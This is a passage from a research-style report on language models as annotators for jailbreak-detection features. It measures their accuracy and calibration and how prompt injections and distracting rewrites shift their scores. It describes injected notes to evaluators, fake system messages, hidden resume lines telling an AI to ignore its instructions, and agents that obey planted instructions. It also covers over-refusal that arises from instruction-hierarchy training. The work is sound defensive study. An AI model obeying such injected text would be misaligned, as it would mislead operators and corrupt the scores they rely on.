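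Subramanian first attributed the common ceiling on HelpSteer2 to noise in the human ratings. But six decision models reached correlations between 0.445 and 0.498, so noise is an incomplete explanation, though the margins of error overlap. The rating scale may be another cause, because the generative models had to write a whole number from 1 to 6. When Opus used the same scale to find the best of 16 replies, it gave the top score to ten of them on average, and its top-ranked reply was correct in 67 per cent of cases. On a scale from 1 to 100, with an instruction to use the whole range, this rose to 91 per cent, and Haiku's figure rose from 51 to 76 per cent. The HelpSteer2 scores come from the short scale, which may have hidden distinctions that a more capable model could make.

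Opus has the highest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table, although it was right most often. The figures cover different items. Haiku's come from 4,822 judgments on four benchmarks, while Opus's come from 1,536, which matches the number of judgments on JudgeBench and LLMBar alone. Opus was wrong in about 7 per cent of its judgments, and its ECE is higher than that. Overconfidence alone can't raise the ECE above the error rate, so Opus must have stated too little confidence in at least some of its correct choices.

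The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It also reflects how well a model separates right from wrong, and Opus had the best Brier score of the four. The two measures can disagree. For example, a hypothetical model that is right 93 per cent of the time and always claims 85 per cent has an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.07, while one that is right 75 per cent of the time and always claims 75 per cent has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.19. A downstream classifier can correct consistent underconfidence during fitting, so Opus's higher ECE is no reason to prefer Haiku for feature scores.

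Subramanian ran each test in the comparison once. The comparison also left out several highly ranked decision models because of their cost or hardware needs, so there may be better ones than those tested. Providers don't publish the sizes of the generative models. Haiku ran without reasoning and Opus ran with it, so any gap between them could come from the model or from the reasoning.

### Size, training and reasoning

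The Kev family of open decision models allows a cleaner test because its developer publishes several sizes. Subramanian tested three of them. The tests also included Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the language model from which Kev-4B was made, with no further training, and Qwen3.5-4B, the chatbot made from the same base. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first two benchmarks and 25 per cent on the third.

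| Model | Parameters (billions) | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 0.8 | 54.0% | 48.4% | 32.7% |
| Kev-4B | 4 | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Kev-9B | 9 | 69.1% | 74.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 4 | 60.9% | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 4 | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

The smallest Kev scored close to chance. Increasing its size from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters added between 13 and 25 points, and increasing it again to 9 billion added at most three. With size held at 4 billion, training as a decision model added almost 22 points on LLMBar but didn't help on RewardBench 2. The 4-billion Kev was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.144 for the smallest and 0.098 for the 9-billion one.

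Reasoning made a larger difference than any increase in model size above 4 billion parameters. With a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B gained 18 points on JudgeBench and matched GPT-5.6's score without reasoning. In 63 per cent of these cases it used up the budget and the program made it answer from unfinished reasoning. Those answers were nearly as accurate as the rest. Subramanian concludes that small decision models fall short on correctness because they don't reason, and that size is not the main cause. The experiment shows that a small model can make up the shortfall by reasoning, but a stronger model can also make it up without reasoning. GPT-5.6 reached 84.4 per cent without reasoning, against 65.6 for the 4-billion-parameter chatbot. For GPT-5.6, reasoning added 9 points on JudgeBench, 2 on LLMBar and nothing to the correlation with human helpfulness ratings.

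Pairs of decision models from the same provider show a similar pattern. Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model beat its 4.5-billion one by 11 to 12 points on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. It also correlated better with the HelpSteer2 ratings, at 0.50 against 0.42. Cloudflare's Clef, with 27 billion parameters, beat its 9-billion version by 8 points on JudgeBench but scored lower on LLMBar, at 64.0 against 70.4 per cent. The three models with 27 billion parameters scored 88.3, 87.1 and 64.0 per cent on LLMBar. Among encoders on the clinical platform, models of equal size also differed more than models of different sizes.

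Splitting the judgment into smaller questions can narrow these gaps. In a second format, Subramanian had the decision models judge each reply separately on a checklist of yes-or-no features, some general and some written for the prompt by Haiku, and averaged the answers. On LLMBar, the 14 models scored between 64.0 and 88.5 per cent when they compared two replies directly, and between 78.5 and 87.8 per cent with the checklist. The weaker models improved, while the strongest scored about the same. On JudgeBench the range hardly changed, presumably because checking a feature such as whether every calculation is correct is as hard as the original task. The checklist therefore reduces the advantage of a larger annotator when the features are easy to recognise. Very small models can still score much lower, however. With the checklist, Kev-0.8B scored only 60.1 per cent on LLMBar, compared with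 81.1 for Kev-4B and 81.4 for Kev-9B.

### Harm labels and the people who set them

Studies of hate speech and harmful content are more relevant to safety classifiers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters on texts that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or helpfulness. Across datasets and prompting methods, larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 87 per cent of settings.

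The researchers also compared the model's estimate of the share of people who would answer yes with the actual share. The average gap between the two is closely related to the error in a clinical feature score, whose target is an average of six ratings. The gap shrank with model size in 70 per cent of settings. On texts where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, it shrank in only 57 per cent, little better than chance. A larger model therefore predicts what most people would say more reliably than it predicts how divided they are.

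Reasoning did not help here as it had on JudgeBench. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chatbots with models built from the same base and trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer. The reasoning models predicted the majority label better in 36 per cent of comparisons and matched the divided votes better in 18 per cent. Asking the ordinary chatbots to think step by step did improve their estimates of disagreement. Training on problems with one right answer may lead a model to choose one answer even where people disagree. The study's reasoning models belong to the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

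*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also reports that larger models agreed with human raters on safety more often than smaller ones from the same family, except in the GPT-4 and Command R series. But agreement ranged only from 62 to 71 per cent across all the models, so any effect of size was small. Agreement varied as much by type of harm. Every model agreed with the raters less than 60 per cent of the time on self-harm, while the best model reached 78 per cent on sexual material involving children.

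Several studies found no advantage for larger models, but they are weaker tests of size. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models sort hateful comments in Bangla into six categories and concluded that scale doesn't guarantee better labels. Their examples of large models that did badly include GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which are sold as small models and whose sizes the researchers could only estimate. The F1 scores they quote are close together, at 42.4 per cent for GPT-4o Mini on comments about politicians and just over 41 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on another group. These figures show that all the models struggled with Bangla, but they show little about the effect of size.

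*When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) compared 12 models on judging whether a claim in a hateful message is worth fact-checking. Larger models agreed with the human annotator no more often than small or medium ones. OLMo2-32B did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers merged the two categories of claims not worth checking, kappa rose to 0.48, about the same as the agreement between people in an earlier project. Once a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, this measure can show little further improvement.

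The same may apply to *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026), in which Qwen3-14B recognised six forms of hostility between groups better than the other candidate models. Its mean kappa against the final human labels was 0.59, compared with 0.64 between the human annotators before they discussed their disagreements. The researchers excluded the cases that people couldn't resolve, so the test set was easier than what a live system would handle.

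*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared models with human consensus on a narrower task, judging whether a piece of written reasoning mentions a particular consideration. All the models had a kappa above 0.6, and the best approached the 0.74 between the two human annotators. The small GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the consensus more often than GPT-5.2-pro, and ordinary GPT-5.2 also beat its "pro" version. The study attributes this to the task depending more on following instructions than on general ability. If so, the task resembles many feature questions, which ask only whether something is present in the text.

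Agreement among large models doesn't show that their ratings match people's. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), three large models gave similar harmfulness ratings to smaller models' replies, but their ratings did not match those of students or experts. A team that checked a new annotator only against another large model would have thought these ratings were accurate. The study dates from early 2025 and tested only two prompts, so it is better evidence about this method of checking than about current models.

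### Which features gain from size

RewardBench 2 sorts its items by the property that distinguishes the best reply. Subramanian gives the following accuracies.

| What the best reply does better | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the topic | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Gets the facts right | 86% | 93% | 94% |
| Solves a mathematical problem | 72% | 75% | 89% |
| Meets an exact constraint | 48% | 62% | 81% |
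| Handles a harmful or sensitive request well | 87% | 94% | 88% |

Each row has only a few dozen items, so differences of a few points may be chance. The large gaps are in mathematics and exact constraints, where a model has to work something out or count. A larger model is almost no better at judging whether a response stays on topic, and Kev-4B scored 93 per cent on this in a direct comparison. Opus was no better than Haiku on safety.

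In a test with web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in a browser, models were asked directly for features. Experts had recorded for 292 attempts whether the agent succeeded, whether it repeated actions needlessly and whether it caused unintended side effects. On success, ROC-AUC rose from 0.87 for Haiku to 0.93 for Opus with reasoning, with Kev-4B at 0.89. On needless repetition, F1 rose from 84 to 90 per cent. On side effects, all four generative set-ups had an F1 between 27 and 34 per cent, and Haiku's was the highest. Only 19 attempts had side effects, so the ranking of the models is weak evidence, but the low scores of all four suggest that something other than model size made the task difficult. The models received a log of the agent's actions and the text of the final page, and these may not have shown what else had changed.

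Accuracy also improved unevenly across the propositions that Mu and colleagues tested. From Medium to Large, accuracy rose from 68 to 99 per cent on whether a reply includes a disclaimer, from 54 to 86 on whether it suggests specific solutions, and only from 87 to 91 on whether it is judgmental. Judgmental language is a matter of tone, and careful people can disagree about it.

Reliability also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that language models identified overt harm such as violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured the consistency of the judgments without human reference labels, so their result shows where annotators are unstable but not whether larger ones are right. Medicine is also a regulated field, so models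 would probably annotate a feature for unsafe clinical instructions less reliably too.

The clinical platform's medical relevance feature most resembles staying on topic, which Kev-4B did well on. Kev-4B has about twelve times as many parameters as the largest encoder tested on the platform, while Kev-0.8B was close to guessing on most tests. If the resemblance holds, an annotator with a few billion parameters might improve on the encoders, but a much larger one would add little. The gain is likely to be even smaller for professionalism and ethical behaviour, because raters may disagree about the norms involved. A new feature for medical validity, which could catch the instruction to listen to a patient's forehead, would require factual knowledge and some reasoning, so the case for a larger model is strongest there.

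## How distracting or instructing text moves the scores

The conjecture from the clinical study also predicts that larger annotators' scores will move less when someone changes a text to mislead the annotator. The accuracy tests in the previous section did not measure this. A text can mislead an annotator by distracting it or by giving it instructions.

A student might ask the simulated patient to reveal the diagnosis and add a sentence telling whoever rates the message to give it full marks. The added sentence is an injection because it instructs the annotator how to score the message. If the student instead puts the request inside a joke, an angry complaint or a reference to a textbook, the added text is a distraction, which may change the annotator's scores without giving it any instructions.

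Injection is possible because a generative annotator receives the operator's instructions and the student's message as one sequence of tokens. Special markers separate the two parts, but the model learned to treat them differently only from examples. A sentence in the message can therefore affect the answer in the same way as a sentence in the instructions. The clinical detector's encoders take no written instructions, so they process an inserted instruction only as more text, which may still change the score unpredictably.

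Distracting text can change scores even when the annotator follows the right instructions. In training data, good answers tend to be calm, thorough and well referenced, so tone, length and citations are useful clues to quality. These clues mislead an annotator when someone changes them without changing the content. What counts as a distraction depends on the feature being scored. An angry tone should lower a question's score for professionalism but should not affect its score for medical relevance.

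### Instructions and claims inside a reply

Subramanian tested injection on 150 pairs of replies from JudgeBench and 150 from LLMBar by adding a short text to the worse reply in each pair. The text was a note to the evaluator that recommended the reply and claimed it had passed a check, a fake system message that imitated an instruction from the operator, or a plain claim that the reply was correct, not addressed to the evaluator. Every model's instructions included a warning to ignore claims about grading inside the replies. The attack success rate is the share of pairs that a model judged correctly without the added text and wrongly with it.

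The table covers the generative models and eight of the 14 decision models. In the checklist column, a decision model answers yes-or-no questions about each reply separately.

| Annotator | Parameters (billions) | Note, direct comparison | Note, checklist | Fake system message, direct comparison | Claim of correctness, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | not published | 0.4% | – | 0.4% | 1.1% |
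| GPT-5.6, reasoning | not published | 1.1% | – | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | not published | 2.3% | – | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Haiku 5.5 | not published | 2.3% | – | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 77.3% | – | 42.8% | – |
| DReX-Max | 27 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| pplx-decider | 27 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| pplx-flash | 4.5 | 16.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 27 | 17.7% | 6.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
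| Clef-flash | 9 | 40.4% | 16.7% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Jev | not published | 23.3% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Kev-4B | 4 | 32.2% | 24.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Mercury-Decide | not published | 49.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

The note reversed 0.4 to 2.3 per cent of the correct verdicts from the four commercial generative set-ups, but 77.3 per cent of those from the small chatbot Qwen3.5-4B. For the 14 decision models, the share ranged from 0 to 49 per cent, with five models below 5 per cent and the other nine above 16 per cent.

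An annotator's accuracy on the unaltered pairs was a poor guide to how well it resisted the note. Mercury-Decide and Jev are among the five most accurate decision models, and both are more accurate than Haiku on JudgeBench and LLMBar. Yet the note reversed about half of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and almost a quarter of Jev's, compared with one in 43 for Haiku. A team that chooses an annotator by accuracy alone could easily pick one that users can manipulate.

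The note, which combines a claim with a recommendation, had the largest effect on every model that was vulnerable to it. Mercury-Decide was vulnerable to the note but almost always resisted the fake system message. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's verdicts in direct comparisons, but the fake system message reversed 5.1 per cent of them, and 21.7 per cent with the checklist. A test that uses only one kind of inserted text can therefore miss a model's vulnerability to another kind.

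The checklist is the format closest to feature scoring, and it made eight of the nine vulnerable decision models more resistant to the note. One likely reason is that a claim of correctness is relevant to some questions, such as whether the facts are right, but hardly to others, such as whether the reply stays on topic. Averaging the answers dilutes its effect. An order to award top marks applies to every question, so averaging dilutes it less. With the checklist, the fake system message reversed between 17 and 22 per cent of verdicts by DReX-Max, DReX v2.0 and Span-02, two to four times as many as in direct comparisons.

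Several details of the test probably make the commercial models look safer than they would be as annotators of user messages. The models only compared replies, so they always saw an untouched reply next to the altered one, whereas an annotator that rates a single message has nothing to compare it with. For Kev-4B, the claim of correctness reversed 9.8 per cent of verdicts in direct comparisons but 25.3 per cent when the model rated each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 6. The attack success rate also counts only shifts large enough to change the winner, but a downstream classifier receives smaller shifts too. Subramanian wrote the inserted texts for this test and didn't adapt them to any model's weaknesses.

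### When the attempt counts against the text

Haiku judged 74.6 per cent of the pairs correctly without the note and 88.1 per cent with it. Given the attack success rate of 2.3 per cent, the note must have turned about 60 per cent of Haiku's wrong verdicts into right ones. Subramanian suggests that the model treated the note as evidence against the reply that contained it.

Haiku hadn't become better at judging the replies themselves. The inserted text was always in the worse reply, so a model could have scored 100 per cent just by marking down whichever reply contained it. If the text had been in the better reply, marking that reply down would have lowered Haiku's accuracy. The experiment didn't include this case, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores an injection from one that marks down the reply containing it.

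An annotator that lowers its scores for professionalism or medical relevance when a message contains an injection changes what those scores measure. Lowering them may still seem right for a jailbreak detector, since a student with an ordinary question has little reason to give a classifier instructions. The size and direction of the change depend on the model. The same note lowered Haiku's scores and raised Qwen3.5-4B's. A classifier fitted to ordinary messages cannot learn how either model responds to injections.

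A separate yes-or-no feature could record whether the message contains an attempt to influence its own rating, keeping this information apart from the other scores. In the invented example from the section on errors, raising all four scores by 0.75 lowered z to −0.5, so the message passed with a jailbreak probability of 38 per cent. If the new feature has a weight of 3 and the annotator detects the attempt, z rises to 2.5 and the probability to 92 per cent.

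The operator couldn't estimate that weight from the clinical data, because none of the published messages contains an instruction to the annotator. The operator would have to collect or write examples of such messages, or block them with a fixed rule. The examples should also include harmless messages that mention grading, such as a student's question about how the simulator marks an interview. Asking the same annotator for this feature in the same call as the others is risky, because an instruction that controls its other answers may control this one too. A separate model is a safer choice.

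### Citations, tone and length

The commercial models that resisted injection were still affected by distraction. Subramanian sampled 150 items from each of the four sets in CALM, a benchmark for which other researchers had rewritten answers to bring out known biases in judges. Some rewrites added a fake citation to the worse answer, lengthened it or made it cheerful. Others gave the better answer an angry, fearful or sad tone. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed in either direction.

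| Annotator | Citation of a book | Citation of a web page | Better answer angry | Better answer fearful | Better answer sad | Worse answer cheerful | Worse answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 31 | 28 | 69 | 82 | 79 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 33 | 32 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 29 | 30 | 86 | 78 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 31 | 27 | 91 | 71 | 58 | 2 | 3 |
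| Kev-4B, direct comparison | 24 | 17 | 60 | 86 | 93 | 1 | 1 |
| Kev-4B, checklist | 31 | 19 | 31 | 40 | 45 | 18 | 15 |

Fake citations changed about 30 per cent of verdicts in all four commercial set-ups. Opus did no better here than Haiku, although the note to the evaluator almost never misled Opus. Kev-4B changed fewer verdicts than any of them in direct comparisons. To detect a fake citation, a model has to know that the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the answer, because the citation contains no instruction that could look suspicious.

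Emotional rewriting changed most of the commercial models' verdicts. Opus changed fewer verdicts than Haiku when the better answer was rewritten to sound sad, but more when it was rewritten to sound angry. Reasoning made GPT-5.6 more resistant to every citation and emotional rewrite, though only by 2 to 10 points. The checklist roughly halved the effect of anger, fear and sadness on Kev-4B, a larger improvement than the commercial set-ups got from reasoning or a stronger model. But it also made Kev-4B more sensitive to cheerfulness and length, and reduced its accuracy on the original answers to 69 per cent, from 89 per cent in direct comparisons.

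If a rewrite changed an answer's substance as well as its tone, a new verdict would be reasonable, so Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus compare each rewrite with its original. Both found the substance unchanged in at least 83 per cent of cases for every type of rewrite in the table, and restricting the test to these cases hardly changed the results. CALM also has citations written as quotations, but only 6 per cent of those rewrites passed the check, so the table omits them.

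Subramanian calls the effect of tone a bias. That is plausible, because the instructions ranked correctness first, then compliance with the request, then helpfulness. However, they warned only against rewarding length, formatting and a confident tone. They didn't tell the models to disregard anger or sadness, and people might also find an angry answer less helpful. The results therefore don't show how much a change of tone would affect a model's verdicts if its instructions named the one property to score and explicitly excluded tone. The models also responded to content. When the rewriting put flawed reasoning into the better answer, which should change the verdict, the commercial set-ups stopped choosing that answer in 89 to 97 per cent of cases.

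Extra length alone changed few verdicts in CALM, but elaborate presentation had a stronger effect in RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect replies in different styles. GPT-5.6 was 11.3 points less accurate when the incorrect reply was the more elaborate one than when the correct reply was. The loss was 19.2 points for Haiku and 26.0 for Kev-4B. Larger decision models lost somewhat less accuracy than smaller ones from the same provider: 23.3 points for pplx-decider compared with 28.9 for pplx-flash, and 25.6 for Clef compared with 33.1 for Clef-flash.

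Changing the question had a larger effect. Subramanian gave the decision models a reference answer and asked only whether a reply's final answer agreed with it. With this question, Kev-4B became 1.9 points more accurate when the worse reply was the more elaborate one, and Jev's loss shrank from 12.9 points to 0.1. A student's message has no reference answer, but developers can still make a feature narrow and factual, for instance by asking whether a message requests a symptom, a test result or part of the medical history. Style is less likely to affect the answer to such a question than a general rating of medical relevance.

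A large amount of irrelevant text can also mislead an annotator. On LongRewardBench, which tests judgments about long documents, Kev-4B chose the better reply in 78 per cent of cases when the input had about 4,000 tokens, roughly level with the commercial models. At 8,000 tokens its accuracy fell to 59 per cent, while GPT-5.6 stayed at 85. Over all lengths that Kev-4B could process, it reached 62.5 per cent, Haiku 70.8, Opus 72.2 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning 81.0. Single messages on the clinical platform are far too short for this to matter, but the input could reach such lengths if the annotator receives a long conversation with every message.

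The clinical researchers' conjecture was mainly about distraction, so these results are more relevant to it than the injection tests are. The results give it mixed support, because stronger models handled elaborate presentation and long inputs better but were hardly better with citations or tone. None of the tests measured how much inserting a joke into a text changed its relevance score.

### Whether size protects an annotator

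Subramanian concludes from Qwen3.5-4B's results that injection mainly affects small judges. Results from the Kev family, tested in three sizes, only partly support this claim. The table shows how often the note to the evaluator reversed a correct verdict.

| Format | 0.8 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 23% | 32% | 36% |
| Checklist | 42% | 24% | 16% |

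In direct comparisons, the larger models were easier to mislead. This may be partly because the smallest model hardly responded to the replies' content. Its accuracy was close to chance, and on JudgeBench it changed 68 per cent of its verdicts when the two replies swapped places. A model that decides largely by position will often ignore a note as well. Kev-4B and Kev-9B both scored well above chance and were misled at rates of 32 and 36 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

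With the checklist, resistance to the note improved with each increase in model size. Kev-4B and Kev-9B are almost equally accurate with the checklist on JudgeBench and LLMBar, so Kev-9B's greater resistance is unlikely to come from better judgment in general. But the larger model was less resistant to the fake system message, which reversed 8.4 per cent of its verdicts with the same checklist, compared with 3.6 per cent of Kev-4B's.

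Other providers' models vary at least as much. The note reversed fewer verdicts from the larger Perplexity and Cloudflare models than from their smaller ones (see the first table). In the DReX series, it reversed 17.7 per cent of verdicts from the 9-billion-parameter version, none from the 27-billion version and 27.8 per cent from the 35-billion version. These versions differ in training and design as well as size. Among the three decision models with 27 billion parameters, the reversal rate ranged from 0 to 17.7 per cent.

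Two earlier studies of attacks on judges are consistent with this. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that robustness depended strongly on the prompt template and the judge model. No model family was robust throughout, and stronger or reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. They found that parameter count didn't predict vulnerability among open models, although GPT-5 was more robust than GPT-5-Mini.

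Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, report a much larger set of results, but they tested agents, which carry out tasks for a user, rather than annotators. Each agent worked on a computer by entering commands, and it came across an attacker's instruction in files, program output or other material. The researchers combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks and ran 19 models, giving 26,220 attacked runs without defences. A run counted as compromised if GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found that the inserted instruction had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The average compromise rate was 19.6 per cent.

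The table compares smaller and larger models from the same family. "Completed" is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finished the user's own task.

| Smaller model | Compromised | Completed | Larger model | Compromised | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 13.8% | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7% | 47.1% | Gemma-3-27B | 13.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 62.9% | Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 63.1% |
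| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 63.3% | GPT-5 | 26.3% | 94.3% |

Attackers compromised GPT-5 about three times as often as GPT-5-Nano. Automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as altered login credentials, also showed a higher rate for GPT-5 (25.8 per cent) than for GPT-5-Nano (5.6 per cent). The newer GPT-5.4 was between the two on both measures. Across the models, the compromise rate correlated only weakly (−0.28) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the figure isn't evidence of resistance.

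A more capable agent can be more vulnerable to an inserted instruction because it is better able to carry it out. According to Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated the instruction as a normal part of the job and followed it along with the user's task. This can take several correct commands in a row, and a weaker agent may fail before it finishes or may never open the file that contains the instruction. An annotator always receives the whole text and can obey by returning a different number, which even the smallest model can do. GPT-5-Nano's low rate of compromise as an agent is therefore weak evidence that it would be a safe annotator. Low skill doesn't reliably protect agents either, since Llama-3.2-3B completed the fewest tasks of all the models and had the third-highest rate of compromise.

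The percentages also depend on the experimental set-up. When the researchers repeated successful attacks with the same model in two commercial coding tools, only 22 per cent succeeded again. GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with people about which runs were compromised (a kappa of 0.53) and tended to miss some, so the true rates may be higher. Combining three models in a panel raised the kappa to 0.92.

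Changes to the prompt had a larger effect than model size did within any model family. The researchers tested these changes with five models on attacks and tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. An explicit warning against instructions in outside material cut the share of compromised runs from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, and marking such material with labelled delimiters cut it by 32.5 points. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, lowered it to about 44 per cent. The reductions would be smaller on less vulnerable tasks, because the starting rate in this set was three times the overall average.

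With the warning, attacks compromised Qwen3-4B in only 1.4 per cent of runs. Subramanian's instructions also contained a warning, but the note still reversed 77.3 per cent of the verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a later model of the same size. The tasks, attacks and wording all differ, so these results don't show why the rates differ. Still, a prompt that protects a small model acting as an agent may not protect a similar one acting as an annotator.

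### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to weight instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this with GPT-5-Mini. They ranked system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and last the output of tools such as a search engine. The model is meant to follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones.

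They express the rule in terms of sets. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. At each level,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the developer's message tells an annotator to rate medical relevance by a written definition, and the user's message, which deserves a 1 under that definition, includes an instruction to rate it 3. The annotator can't follow both, so under the rule it should ignore the user's instruction. But if the developer's message asks only for a number from 1 to 3, a response of 3 literally satisfies both instructions, and the rule doesn't exclude the user's. A precise definition of each level on the scale therefore helps a model recognise that an instruction in the text conflicts with its task. The ranking also requires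 the rating instructions and the message to be in different roles. If a developer pastes both into one user message, they have the same priority.

The training used reinforcement learning on deliberately easy tasks, such as including a certain word in the response or keeping a number secret. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the higher-ranking instruction, and revised them based on the results. A short program checked each response, instead of a judge that either model could deceive. In the group of tasks closest to annotation, GPT-5-Mini had to find certain information in a message and return it in a fixed format. Guo and colleagues count this group among the harder ones.

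Robustness here means the share of responses that followed the highest-ranking instruction when instructions conflicted. Averaged over 16 tests, it rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. It rose from 44 to 100 per cent on an internal set of injection attacks against agents, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. It stayed at 86 per cent for conflicts between system and developer messages.

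After training, the model did as well as before on science and mathematics questions, but its responses to everyday requests lost some quality. The share of comparisons it won against OpenAI's older model o1 fell from 71 to 66 per cent. The researchers also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training, so that the model would not learn to refuse them. Without these examples, its average score on tests for needless refusal was 83.1 per cent instead of 95.0. An annotator trained in the same way could develop a similar habit and give low scores to any message that mentions ratings or rules.

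The model's size stayed the same, so these gains came from training alone. The study doesn't compare them with what a larger model would achieve, and it doesn't test the trained model as an annotator. Training may be one reason models of equal size differ so much in Subramanian's results, since their developers may have put very different amounts of effort into this kind of training.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success, and let them revise their messages after each failure. The attackers eventually succeeded on 36.2 per cent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one. When the trained model also checked its own responses for violations, they succeeded on 7.1 per cent. Single attempts against the trained model succeeded about 0.4 per cent of the time, but the attackers made 52 attempts per task on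 average.

An automated attacker that learned from its results also succeeded steadily more often against the trained model, though checking the responses slowed its progress. Subramanian's comparison used one fixed text per trial, so the commercial models' low reversal rates apply to a first attempt. A user may be able to keep rewording a message until the detector lets it through, within any limit the operator sets on attempts.

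## Model choice and prompt design in resume labelling

Most of the injection tests described so far measured which of two replies a model preferred. The job site Indeed ran an experiment closer to feature scoring, in which annotators gave graded labels to single documents written by people with a motive to influence the result. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) describes how Indeed rates the match between a resume and each of an employer's criteria. Indeed had used heuristics and conventional machine learning for this, and the researchers were testing whether language models could replace these methods.

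Some applicants were already trying to influence such models. Akdemir and Levy found resumes with lines that told any AI to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. These lines were always in very small white type, so a recruiter would not see them.

### The task and the test

The annotator receives a list of criteria, a job description and a resume, and gives each criterion a label from 0 to 4. A 0 means that nothing in the resume proves or implies that the applicant meets the criterion. Each label is a feature score, although the experiment had no downstream classifier.

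The researchers wrote ten texts with the help of Gemini 2.5. Two imitate official messages, one a system override and the other a mandatory validation test. One claims that the CEO has already chosen the candidate, and another threatens to shut the model down. Five appeal to pity or guilt, for example by describing a single parent who can't feed three children. The last is a plain order to ignore all instructions. The researchers put three copies of one text into each resume, under the heading "Evaluation Instructions". They combined the ten texts with five OpenAI models, twelve prompt designs and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments.

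Every experiment used the same 50 matches between a job and an applicant, with 485 criteria in total. The annotator labelled the resumes with and without the inserted text, and the researchers tested whether the share of 0 labels had fallen:

z = (p₀ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₀ is the share without the text, p₁ is the share with it, p is the average of the two, and n is 485. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, z must exceed 1.645. If 28 per cent of the labels are 0 without the text, that share must fall by almost 5 percentage points to reach significance.

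With 1,200 such tests, some will succeed by chance. Akdemir and Levy say they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests and raises the required fall to between 10 and 11 points. But the success rates they report match the uncorrected p-values in their appendix. The table gives the success rates with and without the correction, along with the reported rates for each model's best and worst combination of prompt and format.

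| Model | Reported success rate | With the correction | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 24.6% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 38.8% | 0% | 100% |

### Why neither size nor reasoning predicts the order

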